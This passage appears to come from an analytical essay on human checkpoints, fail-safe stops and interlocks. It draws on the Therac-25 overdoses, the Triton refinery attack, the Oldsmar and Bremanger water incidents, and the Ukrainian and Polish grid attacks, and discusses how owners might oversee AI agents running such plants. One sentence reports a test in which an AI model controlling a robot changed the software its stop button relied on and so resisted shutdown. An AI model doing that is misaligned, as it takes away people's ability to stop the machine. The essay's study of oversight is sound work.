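Her decision made sense given what she had been taught and what usually happened. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, describes a clinic where an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions occurred on some days. The operator's manual did not explain the codes. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. People can come to approve a software agent's requests out of habit in much the same way. Her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms", so she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

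The operators were a weak checkpoint because they had little information independent of the machine. The beam was so intense that it saturated the radiation detectors, which then indicated a low dose. An operator who studied the screen carefully would have concluded that the patient needed more radiation. The patients' own reactions were the only real warning, and in Tyler the equipment for seeing and hearing them did not work.

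No operator could have reacted in time to prevent the first dose in Tyler, but an operator had plenty of time before the second. In Yakima in 1987, each of the two exposures probably delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads. Stopping after the first would have halved the overdose, but the patient would still have received about 50 times the prescribed amount.

Operators could stop the treatment by declining to continue, ordering the beam off from the console, or using emergency switches. These options were of little use when nothing on the screen indicated a reason to stop.

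The checkpoint could also fail for the same reason as the other protections, because the same software set up the beam, checked the set-up and reported the result. Under the rules of layer of protection analysis, the operator would have received no credit as a safeguard.

Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue" in the accidents. That seems right for the first dose each patient received, which no error message could have prevented. It is less convincing for the repeat doses, because a message that the dose might be dangerously high would probably have stopped the Tyler operator from pressing the key again.

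For about three months after the Hamilton accident, AECL asked users to check the turntable by eye before treatment. The check gave them information independent of the software, but AECL withdrew the advice once it had modified the switches. The check might not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, since that fault arose at the console after the operator had left the room.

The hospital physicists were a better checkpoint. Hager had days to investigate, the authority to withdraw the machine and his own measuring equipment. Even his detector saturated at first, reading about 804 rads until he adjusted it and found that the dose was over 4,000. In Yakima, the physicist exposed film under the suspected conditions and matched it to a film the operator had accidentally left under the patient. Their work protected later patients but could not help those already burned.

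### Keeping the stop separate from the software

Engineers commonly design emergency stops to be fail-safe, so that a fault in the stop circuit also stops the machine. Typically, current flowing through the button's circuit holds a power switch closed. If someone presses the button, a wire is cut or the power fails, the current stops and the switch opens. The motor then loses its supply, whatever the controlling software is doing. An interlock on a door or guard can work the same way, but without anyone having to notice the danger.

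ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) gives the design principles for emergency stops and is still current. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026) covers emergency-stop devices that latch mechanically, so a button stays in the stop position until somebody resets it. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016) covers a machine's electrical equipment, including programmable electronics, and has requirements for emergency stops and for "safe torque off", which removes the power a motor needs to turn. Some safety relays monitor themselves and the stop circuit, according to *E Stop safety measures*, a guide from the supplier Motor Control Warehouse.

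Modern safety equipment can contain software, but it should be separate from the software that runs the machine. If a stop signal has to pass through the system it is meant to stop, that system may not act on it after freezing, misreading the situation or being badly modified, which is when somebody is likely to press the stop button. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports a 2026 test in which the AI model controlling a robot could change the software that the robot's stop button depended on. The model prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

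An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the problem in time. The ISO standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and a machine whose beam delivers an overdose in under a second nearly fits that description. The Therac-25 needed an interlock that acted before the beam came on, or a circuit that cut the beam off after one pulse.

Fail-safe design also requires a safe state. For a radiotherapy machine, that means the beam is off. A reactor's cooling pump may be more dangerous stopped than running, so the owner may need a second pump or another way to remove the heat.

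### When the hardware is the problem

Hardware interlocks can fail too, as the high-level switch at Buncefield did. AECL's investigation of the Hamilton accident also found weaknesses in the Therac-25's hardware. One broken connection could make the turntable's position ambiguous, and a locking pin could engage while the turntable was far out of place. But the switches that sensed the turntable's position only sent signals to the software, so they were not an independent layer of protection.

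An imperfect interlock can still prevent most accidents. On the Therac-25, an interlock that covered the faults behind all six overdoses and failed independently one time in ten would have prevented an average of 5.4 of them.

Needless stops delay treatment and teach staff to ignore warnings. But a stop can look needless when it isn't. The blown fuses in Chicago must have seemed like an irritating quirk, but the circuits were responding to a fault that killed people elsewhere. Relying on software did not eliminate needless stops either, as the clinic with 40 malfunctions a day found.

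Bypassing is harder to assess, because staff have a reason to defeat an interlock that often interrupts their work and are unlikely to keep careful records of doing so. The Therac-25 effectively had a built-in bypass, since operators could dismiss a warning with one keystroke. In newer systems, Leveson has found interfaces that let operators turn off alarms without showing that they are off, so the next operator may not know. She advises making a safe state easy to reach and hard to leave. AECL's final changes did this by making operators re-enter the whole treatment after any dose-related interruption.

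Bypassing a hardware interlock usually requires going to the machine, and it disables the protection on that machine alone. A software error can remove the protection from every machine that runs the same program. This is a strong reason to keep some protection in hardware, but that hardware has to work independently of the software. According to Leveson, software often controls the hardware backups that remain in safety-critical systems. Such a backup can fail along with the system it is supposed to check, even if nobody has bypassed it.

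## Triton, 2017: an attack on a plant's safety system

In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a Saudi refinery and put malicious software, now known as Triton, on its controllers. This system has to work when the ordinary controls and the operators have failed, and an owner would depend on it most after handing the operators' work to an AI agent. The attack happened years before AI agents could take part in one.

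### Two shutdowns, two months apart

The plant was Petro Rabigh, a very large refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. E&E News reconstructed the events from interviews and unpublished documents. On a Saturday in June, a safety controller shut down part of the complex for no obvious reason. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the controller, tested it on site and then in their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

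At 7:43 pm on 4 August, the safety equipment shut part of the complex down again. The engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators looked beyond the safety equipment and found that intruders had compromised at least six of the safety controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week, and at first nobody could rule out a malicious insider.

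Analysts regard the June investigation as a missed opportunity. The specialists had plenty of time and had the controller to examine, but they were looking for a malfunction, much as the makers of the Therac-25 had looked for an electrical problem after the first overdose in Tyler. The refinery may therefore have run for two months with less protection than its staff believed. Staff can easily overlook such a loss because a safety system does nothing visible until there is an emergency.

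A team from Saudi Aramco, which part-owned the plant, could not remove the intruders, so the plant hired the US security company FireEye. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led Aramco's investigation, said the work was nerve-racking, according to WaterISAC's *Inside Triton, the World's "Most Murderous" Malware* (2019). The plant had restarted by then, and his team no longer trusted its safety systems.

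### Why the plant shut down safely

The August shutdown began when several safety controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Nobody had to approve the shutdown. The controllers are fail-safe, which means they stop the process if they can't confirm that they are working properly.

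People had little to do with the shutdown itself. The operators saw no sign of trouble, so they could not have pressed a button in time. People helped afterwards, when the company refused to accept a second unexplained shutdown and the investigation exposed the intruders. They had the same chance to discover the intruders after the June shutdown.

This is good evidence for fail-safe design, but weaker evidence that the safety system could withstand an attack. The FBI traces the anomaly to errors in the intruders' own software, and an owner can't count on an intruder making mistakes.

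Official accounts of the August shutdown describe a fault that the intruders caused in the safety equipment, and no dangerous temperature or pressure in the refinery. They don't support E&E News's description of the shutdown as a last-gasp effort to prevent a gas release and explosion. In a December alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quoted the US government's industrial security team as saying that "a degraded safety system will not cause a correctly functioning process to misbehave". An accident would have required something else to go wrong as well.

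Without the safety system, the plant would have had one fewer layer of protection against a random upset. In the earlier example of the overheating reactor, losing the safety system alone would make an explosion 100 times more likely. But the investigators at Petro Rabigh concluded that the intruders had also breached the ordinary control system, so neither that system nor operators who relied on its screens could be counted as protection against a deliberate upset.

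Mechanical protection would have remained. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure beneath it is high enough, and attackers can't reprogram it over a network. But relief valves protect only against excess pressure, and toxic gas can escape from a refinery in other ways.

### What the intruders wanted

In October 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, over its connection to Triton, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. A US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021. Prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 24 March 2022, nearly five years after the first shutdown, and Britain sanctioned the institute the same day. The US Treasury then added Gladkikh and the institute's director and deputy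 director to its sanctions list, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware*.

The British and US governments agree that the intruders reached the safety system and caused two emergency shutdowns. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian spy agency behind cyber incidents* adds that the intruders' software could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

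The intruders' purpose is less certain. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that the intruders wanted to be able to damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Gladkikh faces three charges, including an attempt to damage an energy facility, and no court has ruled on them. The *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022) from OFSI, the British Treasury's sanctions office, cites "evidence to suggest" that the shutdown was accidental and that the institute was trying to cause a highly dangerous physical event.

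*What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (Chemical Processing, 2018), by two analysts at the consultancy ARC, explains the usual inference about the attacker's motive. Someone who only wanted to halt production would not have needed to attack the safety system, so interfering with it makes more sense if the attacker wanted a dangerous process to keep running.

That argument makes simple disruption unlikely, but the intruders may have been preparing an explosion, keeping the option for a future conflict, or practising for another target. Sources told E&E News that the intruders meant to keep their access and wait. US prosecutors allege that in 2018 the intruders researched similar American refineries and tried, unsuccessfully, to break into the computers of the company that owned them. The evidence that the intruders were preparing for serious harm is stronger than the evidence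 that they had decided to cause it at Petro Rabigh.

### A key left in the wrong position

The refinery's safety controllers had a key-operated switch that had to be set to "Program" before anyone could reprogram them. According to Chemical Processing, staff had left the key in that position while the plant was running. The ARC analysts think it very likely that the switch alone could have prevented the attack. E&E News reports that the intruders managed to alter only controllers left in "Program".

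Used properly, the key is a stronger checkpoint than an operator watching a screen, because it blocks the change even if nobody notices the intruder or acts in time. The protection is weaker during maintenance, when an engineer has a good reason to unlock the controller.

Once the key is in "Program", safety depends on somebody remembering to turn it back. *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode* (Mustard and Ayala, 2023) reports that maintenance teams routinely leave keys in "Program" or in a third position, "Remote", which usually lets them change the controller's mode over the network. If they don't, a technician has to walk to the controller, turn the key, return to the workstation to make the change, and go back to lock the controller.

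The refinery's staff may have had the same reason. The time saved is modest. If the walking takes 15 minutes per change and a technician makes 50 changes a year, avoiding it saves about 12 hours a year. The saving should be smaller for a safety controller, since engineers change it far less often than the ordinary control system. But the technician notices every walk, and the key's position makes no difference to how the plant runs.

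Few other people were likely to notice. Before 2017, operations staff mostly did not know or think about the position of these switches, according to Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*. The missing padlock at Buncefield similarly went unnoticed. In both places, a cheap physical part had stopped providing protection, and normal operation did not reveal the failure.

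Schneider Electric's guidance already told owners never to leave a controller in "Program", to keep it in a locked cabinet, and to display an alarm to operators whenever the key was in that position. Better instructions would therefore not have been enough. The FBI now also recommends regular audits of the physical keys. Audits are a useful addition to the alarm because a person checks the key directly instead of relying on the network. They also give someone outside the maintenance team a reason to care about the key's position.

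An owner who uses an AI agent to maintain controllers will probably feel more pressure to leave the keys in "Remote". If the agent can prepare dozens of changes in a day, walking to the cabinet to turn the key becomes the slowest part of the job. Leaving the key in "Remote" removes that delay, but it also removes the only step that requires a person to be at the cabinet.

### Whether to separate control from safety

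An intruder who can't get from the control system to the safety system has to defeat each one separately. Many plants nonetheless connect them. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, distinguishes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the control and safety systems share | Use in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, and they often come from different suppliers | Typical of older plants |
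| Interfaced | A simple data link | Not given |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineers' workstation | Increasingly common |
| Common | The controller itself | Still rare |

Even without an attacker, a small overlap between failures of the control system and failures of the safety system removes much of the protection. Suppose a safety system fails one time in 100 when it is needed, and so reduces the risk 100-fold. If one in every 100 control system failures also disables the safety system, the reduction falls to about 50-fold. If one in ten does, it falls to about ninefold, roughly the reduction an analyst would credit to a human operator. Owners rarely know how large the overlap is.

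The case for integrating control and safety systems is mainly about cost. Prew, writing for the equipment maker ABB in *Integrated but separate*, argues that integration makes the systems cheaper to design, modify and own. Ayala (2023), in *Protecting Integrated Control and Safety Systems Against Cyber Threats*, lists better communication and simpler operation and maintenance among its well-known advantages. A plant that uses similar equipment for control and safety may also need only one set of spare parts and one training course.

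Some supporters also think integration is safer. *Integrated control system can reduce cybersecurity risk*, published in Control Engineering, argues that two separate systems give the owner more to protect, and that the quality of the protection matters more than the number of systems. The 61508 Association adds that buyers of separate systems tend to assume different suppliers will make different mistakes, whereas makers of integrated systems have to build in differences deliberately and have an outside body certify them. Separate systems don't guarantee independence, because the same contractor can neglect both, as happened at Buncefield.

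Critics reply that a certificate can't remove what the control and safety systems have in common. ProcessOnline's *Integrating control and safety* concedes that a shared platform may save money, but says separate and different hardware and software give the best protection against common design errors. Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb (2022), in *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security*, object that software barriers inside a shared controller still leave both functions using the same memory. The 61508 Association itself accepts that cyber risk rises with integration, and warns that the same team may engineer, modify and maintain both systems.

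The critics have the better argument where a failure could kill many people. Careful certification may control accidental faults well enough, but an intruder looks for whatever the two systems share. The Petro Rabigh attack doesn't settle the question, because the plant's systems were connected in some way and its keys were also in the wrong position, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. After the attack, FireEye and Dragos both recommended isolated networks for safety systems, although the safety standards of the time allowed shared ones. The ARC analysts left the choice to each owner, depending on how much harm an accident at the plant could do.

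Owners can keep some of the benefits of integration by using a one-way gateway, which the FBI recommends. It lets readings leave the safety system but lets nothing in, so operators can still see everything on one display. The owner gives up remote maintenance. Engineers have to go to the safety system to change it, and, as with the key, this inconvenience also protects the system.

Donnelly and colleagues would go further and use safety systems with no software wherever possible. They expect AI-based control systems to need this kind of fallback in autonomous vehicles, and even more in plants and factories. In 2022, such systems were still too expensive for all but major projects, and the researchers wanted manufacturers to mass-produce them so that smaller owners could afford them.

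## Oldsmar and Bremanger: a watched and an unwatched water system

Staff at a waterworks often have longer to catch a mistake than staff at a refinery. In February 2021, an operator in Oldsmar, Florida, reportedly reversed a dangerous chemical setting within minutes. In April 2025, a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, stood open for about four hours before anyone noticed. Neither event injured anyone, so we can't judge from the outcomes alone how much harm the Oldsmar operator's attention prevented.

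### The official account of Oldsmar

Oldsmar is a city of nearly 15,000 people near Tampa. Its water plant can treat 2 million gallons (7.6 million litres) a day, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). The plant adds sodium hydroxide, or lye, to control the water's acidity. Lye is also the main ingredient in liquid drain cleaners, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Florida hack exposes danger to water systems* (2021) lists burns, vomiting, severe pain and bleeding among the effects of lye poisoning.

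At 1:30 pm on 5 February, an operator saw a remote user open the lye controls and raise the level. The operator immediately changed it back. The remote session lasted 3 to 5 minutes, according to *21-015 Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021). Sheriff Bob Gualtieri said the setting had gone from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, which is 111 times the normal level (Pereira, 2021, *Florida city's water treatment system hacked by 'intruder,' investigators say*).

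Somebody had also connected briefly at 8 that morning, which caused no concern because supervisors regularly checked the system remotely. The afternoon session apparently stood out only because the user made a dangerous change. If an AI agent adjusted settings all day, changes would look ordinary too, and the operator would have to notice that the new value was wrong.

Officials said the public was never in danger. Gualtieri estimated that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply, according to Wastewater Digest's *Hacker Altered Chemicals in Oldsmar, Florida, Water Supply*. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said, "We have pH alarms throughout the system", and these would have responded to the change in alkalinity (Connecticut Public, 2021). The mayor, Eric Seidel, said that other controls would have kept a dangerous amount of lye out of the supply. All three had reason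 to reassure residents, and the mayor's claim is hard to assess without knowing which controls he meant.

### Whether anyone broke in

Braithwaite gave a different account in March 2023, after leaving the job. He told a conference of public administrators that the incident was a "non-event" that staff had resolved in two minutes. He said an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then reported the error, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). WUSF (2023) adds that this may have been the same employee people had called a hero for catching the change.

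The FBI's Tampa office said the next month that it was "not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) noted that the office did not say when it had finished investigating or why it had not published its findings. The FBI's statement does not rule out an intrusion, but staff error still seems more likely, since a former official with direct knowledge of the plant describes one and the federal investigation did not confirm an intruder.

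If Braithwaite is right, Oldsmar is no longer evidence that an attentive operator can catch an intruder. It shows an employee correcting their own slip, which safety analysts generally don't count as protection. The employee noticed a wrong click quickly, but would have been much less likely to notice the error if they had believed 11,100 was the right number.

The case is still useful evidence about the plant. If the reported figures are correct, the software accepted a setting 111 times the normal one, whoever entered it. The water would still have taken a day or more to reach customers, and the same alarms would have been in place. An AI agent could enter the same number after misreading a unit, which would be as dangerous to people drinking the water as an attack.

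The dispute also shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards who gave a command. An owner who lets an AI agent work through an operator's screen should record the agent's commands separately from the operator's. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to tell which of them made a mistake.

### Four hours at Bremanger

On 7 April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam on Lake Risevatnet, in western Norway. The valve released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone detected the attack, according to ArcticToday's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). NSM's *Risiko 2026* (2026), the annual risk assessment by Norway's National Security Authority, gives the same figures and reports that the other physical and economic consequences were apparently limited. The dam's owner noticed the problem that day and told the authorities three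 days later, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025).

Norway's Police Security Service (PST) blames a pro-Russian hacktivist group for the operation. The Russian embassy in Oslo has called such accusations "unfounded and politically motivated", according to The Star's *Norway's security service sees stepped-up Russian espionage in Arctic* (2026). PST's *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) describes the operation as unsophisticated, with limited potential for damage, and cites it as an example of how such groups seek attention. The Independent reported that a three-minute video of the dam's control panel appeared on the messaging service Telegram that April.

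The published flow figures support PST's view of the danger. WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) reports that the fully open valve released 497 litres a second more than the dam's required minimum, and that officials said the riverbed could take up to 20,000. The required minimum was 370 litres a second from October to April, according to *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr* (2019) by NVE, the Norwegian water regulator. If that rule still applied in 2025, the dam was releasing about 867 litres a second, or about 4% of the riverbed's capacity, not counting any water that entered the river further down. Over four hours, the extra water came to about 7,200 cubic metres, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools.

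The valve could not open any further, so a longer delay would have wasted more water without increasing the flow. NVE had licensed the lake to supply a fish farm, although some news reports call the site a hydropower dam. As far as the licence shows, no town depended on the lake for drinking water.

### What stood between each event and injury

The table lists the protections that officials described, and whether each one depended on somebody acting.

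| Place | Protection | Published detail | Did it need a person to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldsmar | Operator at the screen | Reversed the setting within minutes | Yes |
| Oldsmar | pH alarms | Located "throughout the system" | Yes, unless an alarm also stopped the feed |
| Oldsmar | Other controls on the dose | Would have prevented a dangerous amount, according to the mayor | Not stated |
| Oldsmar | Time for water to reach the supply | 24 to 36 hours | Yes, because a delay alone does not stop the water |
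| Bremanger | Owner's monitoring | Noticed after about four hours | Yes |
| Bremanger | Size of the valve | 497 litres a second above the minimum when fully open | No |
| Bremanger | Capacity of the river | Up to 20,000 litres a second | No |

The water's long route through Oldsmar's pipes and tanks gave staff more chances to notice the lye and stop it, but would not have made the water safe. At Bremanger, the river could carry the extra water even if nobody was watching.

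The Oldsmar operator had plenty of time and the power to restore the setting, but learned of the change from the control system's screen and corrected it through the same system. Testing a water sample by hand would have provided independent information, and a switch on the feed pump would have been another way to stop the lye. Without these, an analyst applying the rules strictly would give the operator little or no credit, especially if the operator had also made the original mistake.

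The pH alarms seem to be a better safeguard in principle because they measure the water instead of the setting. But if they reached staff only through the control system, a fault in that system could have blocked them. The public statements do not include details of how the alarms were connected.

At Bremanger, the human checkpoint failed for four hours because either nobody had the information that the valve was open or nobody looked at it. The owner could presumably have closed the valve at any point. There was still time to act after four hours only because the open valve was not going to injure anyone.

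The dam at Norway's Braskereidfoss power station had no such margin. In August 2023, during Storm Hans, a grid fault stopped the station's turbines. The floodgates should then have opened to let the river through, but they did not, and part of the dam collapsed. No attacker was involved. The station was out of operation for almost three years, according to Sævold (2026) in *Nesten tre år etter «Hans» er Braskereidfoss kraftverk tilbake i drift*. The river kept flowing whatever the control system did, so someone who noticed the closed gates in time could have made a real difference. The owner has since moved to an operations centre staffed 24 hours a day, according to *IR Braskereidfoss Dam*.

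### Slow and fast processes

A process is slow enough for human correction if people can notice a wrong command and reverse it before harm becomes unavoidable. This depends on the staff as well as the machinery:

time to spare = time until harm is unavoidable − time to notice − time to act

The operator at Oldsmar had at least 24 hours to respond and needed only minutes. Even if staff had taken four hours to notice, as at Bremanger, they would have had about 20 hours left to isolate the water. A four-hour delay would have been far too long at Buncefield, and no operator could have stopped a Therac-25 overdose once the beam came on. Parts of a power grid can collapse within seconds, which also leaves little time for human correction.

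A slow process gives an owner more chances to catch an AI agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent sets the lye dose, and a technician tests the water by hand every eight hours. If a wrong dose takes 24 hours to reach customers, technicians would normally test the water three times before then. If each test missed the problem one time in ten, and the misses were independent, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. The tests would offer less protection if the technicians all used the same badly calibrated meter, and none if the agent also recorded the results.

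With a fast process, the protection has to work before the command takes effect or act automatically right after. A waterworks has fast processes too. Its electrical equipment has to cut off a short circuit in a fraction of a second, so engineers automated that job long ago. An owner therefore can't decide how much supervision an agent needs by treating the whole plant as slow.

AI can't make water travel through a town's pipes faster than the pumps can push it, but it can speed up other parts of an incident, including the search for a control system, as in the AI-assisted intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in 2026. An agent that changes many settings in an hour can also leave staff short of time, because they have to find and reverse every wrong change before the first one causes harm. Staff who could easily correct one setting in a day may struggle to correct several hundred,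 particularly if they can no longer tell which values were right.

### Limits set by software and by size

The simplest protection against a setting of 11,100 would be a controller that rejects it. Engineers can add such a limit at little cost, set it close to the normal dose and change it when conditions change. It works well against slips by a person or an agent. But the limit is stored in software, so anyone who can reprogram the controller may be able to raise it.

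The sizes of pipes, tanks and pumps set limits that software cannot raise. At the plant's full output, a dose of 100 parts per million takes about 760 kilograms of lye a day, while 11,100 parts per million would take about 84 tonnes. A small feed pump could not deliver that much, whatever dose the software was set to, and a storage tank that held only a few tonnes would soon be empty.

If the pump could deliver no more than three times the normal amount, the dose could not exceed 300 parts per million. That water might still be unfit to drink, so the plant would still need alarms and people to respond to them, but they would have to catch a threefold overdose instead of a 111-fold one. Officials do not appear to have published the maximum rate of Oldsmar's pump, which would help show how much of the reported danger was physically possible.

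Physical limits are less precise than software limits because owners have to size equipment for the busiest day. They are also expensive to change, and ordinary maintenance can remove them by accident. A buyer who replaces a worn pump with a larger model may not know that the old pump's size was protecting anyone. The safety file should therefore list the pump's size as a protection, and changing it should require the same review as changing an alarm or an interlock.

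Some equipment has to be large to be safe. The floodgates at Braskereidfoss had to pass a river in flood, so smaller gates would have made the dam more dangerous. Owners of such equipment have to rely on interlocks, independent level sensors and people who can reach the gates and move them by hand.

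## Ukraine 2015 and Poland 2025: power systems after remote control was lost

On 23 December 2015, intruders disconnected substations at three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. Staff restored power by hand. These were the first power cuts publicly acknowledged as the result of a cyber attack. On 29 December 2025, attackers cut the remote links to at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and stopped a turbine at a heat and power plant, but customers kept their electricity and heat.

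The human checkpoint in these cases is a person who can reach equipment that still works and operate it on site. That person may determine whether an outage lasts hours or weeks, but can't prevent the attack or the first minutes of the outage.

### Ukraine: three companies within half an hour

The outages began at about 3:35 pm at Kyivoblenergo, a regional company that lost 30 substations for three hours. Intruders struck all three companies within 30 minutes. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, gives a total of at least 27 substations, and probably more. If Kyivoblenergo's own count is right, the total was at least 30.

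The intruders locked operators out of their workstations. They also disabled communications equipment at substations, so operators could not have restored power remotely even with working screens. At one company, customers struggled to report outages by telephone. Those calls would have given operators information that did not depend on the control system.

The companies switched to manual operations and restored power within hours. Remote commands could no longer reach the affected substations, so staff must have closed the breakers on site. The speed of such a recovery depends heavily on how many crews are available. If each substation takes one crew an hour, including travel, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours, but three crews need ten hours.

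Much of the public account is based on interviews with the companies' staff. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert, confirmed the outages two months later. The American team could not independently review the technical evidence, although SANS analysts saw some of it.

The companies restored power long before they resumed normal operation, and they were still running their networks under constraints at the time of the US alert. SANS and E-ISAC nonetheless rate the attack's effect on the national power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of Ukraine's consumers. It was short largely because staff could restore power by hand, so the low rating is partly due to how well this checkpoint worked.

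Ukraine needed manual operation again a year later. Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation belonging to the grid operator Ukrenergo lost power after another attack. According to Slowik (2018), the company switched to manual mode and began restoring power in 30 minutes.

### Poland: damage without a blackout

The Polish attacks came during low temperatures and snowstorms. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer security teams, concludes in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the attackers' only aim was destruction. They damaged equipment in the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. Distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating.

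In two cases, the attackers also disabled relays that detect and isolate electrical faults. The electricity kept flowing, presumably with less protection against the next fault, much as the refinery at Petro Rabigh kept running between its two shutdowns.

On the same day, the attackers tried to destroy data throughout the internal network of a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software detected and blocked the attempt. Suspicious activity on the network dated back to March, so people had about nine months in which they might have stopped the attackers. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible for all of it.

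The attackers did disrupt a second heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. The attack began at about 7 am, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. It stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water, so the plant could no longer produce electricity and heat together. Recovery began at about 7:30 am, while the intruders were still active in the network, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant Controls via Private Cellular Network* (2026). The public did not learn the details until August 2026, when CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) credited the operators' prompt response with keeping the outage short and the heat on.

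Polish officials disagreed about how close the country came to disaster. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland’s power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026), the digital affairs minister says Poland narrowly avoided a large blackout. The Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026), issued in mid-January, says there was no blackout and no other negative consequences.

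CERT Polska's findings fit neither version well. It reported that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish power system at the time, so the minister's warning is hard to support from the farms alone. But a stopped turbine and damaged substations are clearly negative consequences. In July, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia's Federal Security Service for the attack, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

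### Why the supply held

People made the difference at some of these sites, and technology did at others.

| Site | What stopped working | What kept or restored the supply | Did it need people at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015: three distribution companies | Substations, operators' workstations and remote links | Manual operations | Yes |
| Ukraine, 2016: one substation | The substation's supply | Manual operations | Yes |
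| Poland: at least 30 wind and solar farms | Remote monitoring and control | Generation did not depend on the remote link | No |
| Poland: larger heat and power plant | No reported loss of heat | Security software blocked the attack | No |
| Poland: smaller heat and power plant | A turbine and water treatment | The operators' prompt response | Yes |

The wind and solar farms kept running because their own local controls operated them from moment to moment. A distribution company uses the remote link to supervise a farm and change its output. If the link fails, the local controls can keep following their last instructions. Polish distribution companies also usually restrict how their control systems connect to these sites, which CERT Polska says makes a problem at a farm less likely to spread to the company's own network.

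Good design is only part of the explanation, because CERT Polska also found that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation at the farms. The 30 farms supplied too little of the country's power for this to threaten the grid, but their owners could have lost production.

Poland is therefore weaker evidence for manual operation than the headline result suggests. Staff had to recover from a stoppage only at the smaller heat and power plant, where they were able to start within half an hour. The substations at wind and solar farms typically have no staff, so if equipment there had needed a manual restart, someone would first have had to drive there through snow.

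### What a person at the switch can do

Someone standing beside a breaker can usually see whether it is open or closed without relying on the control room's screens, and can move it by hand if it has a working manual mechanism. This checkpoint therefore does well on two of the four tests: independent information and the power to stop the effect.

Manual operation can also be largely independent of the failure that made it necessary, since nobody can disable a hand lever over a network. But whatever caused the outage may also disable other things crews need. They need telephones or radios to coordinate, because closing breakers in the wrong order can damage equipment or injure somebody working on a line. They also need diagrams of the grid, which are no use if the only copies are on computers that have stopped working.

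Before restoring anything, the crew has to make sure the remote system can't undo the work. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to prepare a way to pause control signals from equipment they no longer trust. Interference was a practical concern at the smaller Polish plant, where the intruders were still active. A persistent AI agent could also undo a crew's work. Many substations have a switch that transfers control from remote to local, which the crew would need to use first.

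Time is the test that manual operation fails if the aim is to prevent an outage. An analyst should therefore count it as a way to reduce the damage:

customer-hours lost per year = attacks per year × customers cut off × hours until power returns

Manual operation changes only how long an outage lasts. Suppose an attack like Ukraine's happens once every ten years and cuts power to 225,000 customers. If crews restore everyone in three hours, the average loss is 67,500 customer-hours a year. If nobody can work the equipment by hand and replacement parts take two weeks, the loss is about 7.6 million, or 112 times as much. The attack rate and the two weeks are invented, but the comparison shows why a checkpoint that prevents no outages can still reduce the average loss as much as a good safety system.

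This works only for harm that builds up gradually, such as the danger to people in an unheated home.

### Where the 15% figure comes from

The OT Cyber Coalition reports that 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. This figure comes from the annual SANS survey of industrial security (2026).

SANS surveyed 696 people who work in the field. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, the question was whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, without the central control system. The answers were:

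| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |
| Remainder, presumably not capable | 11% |

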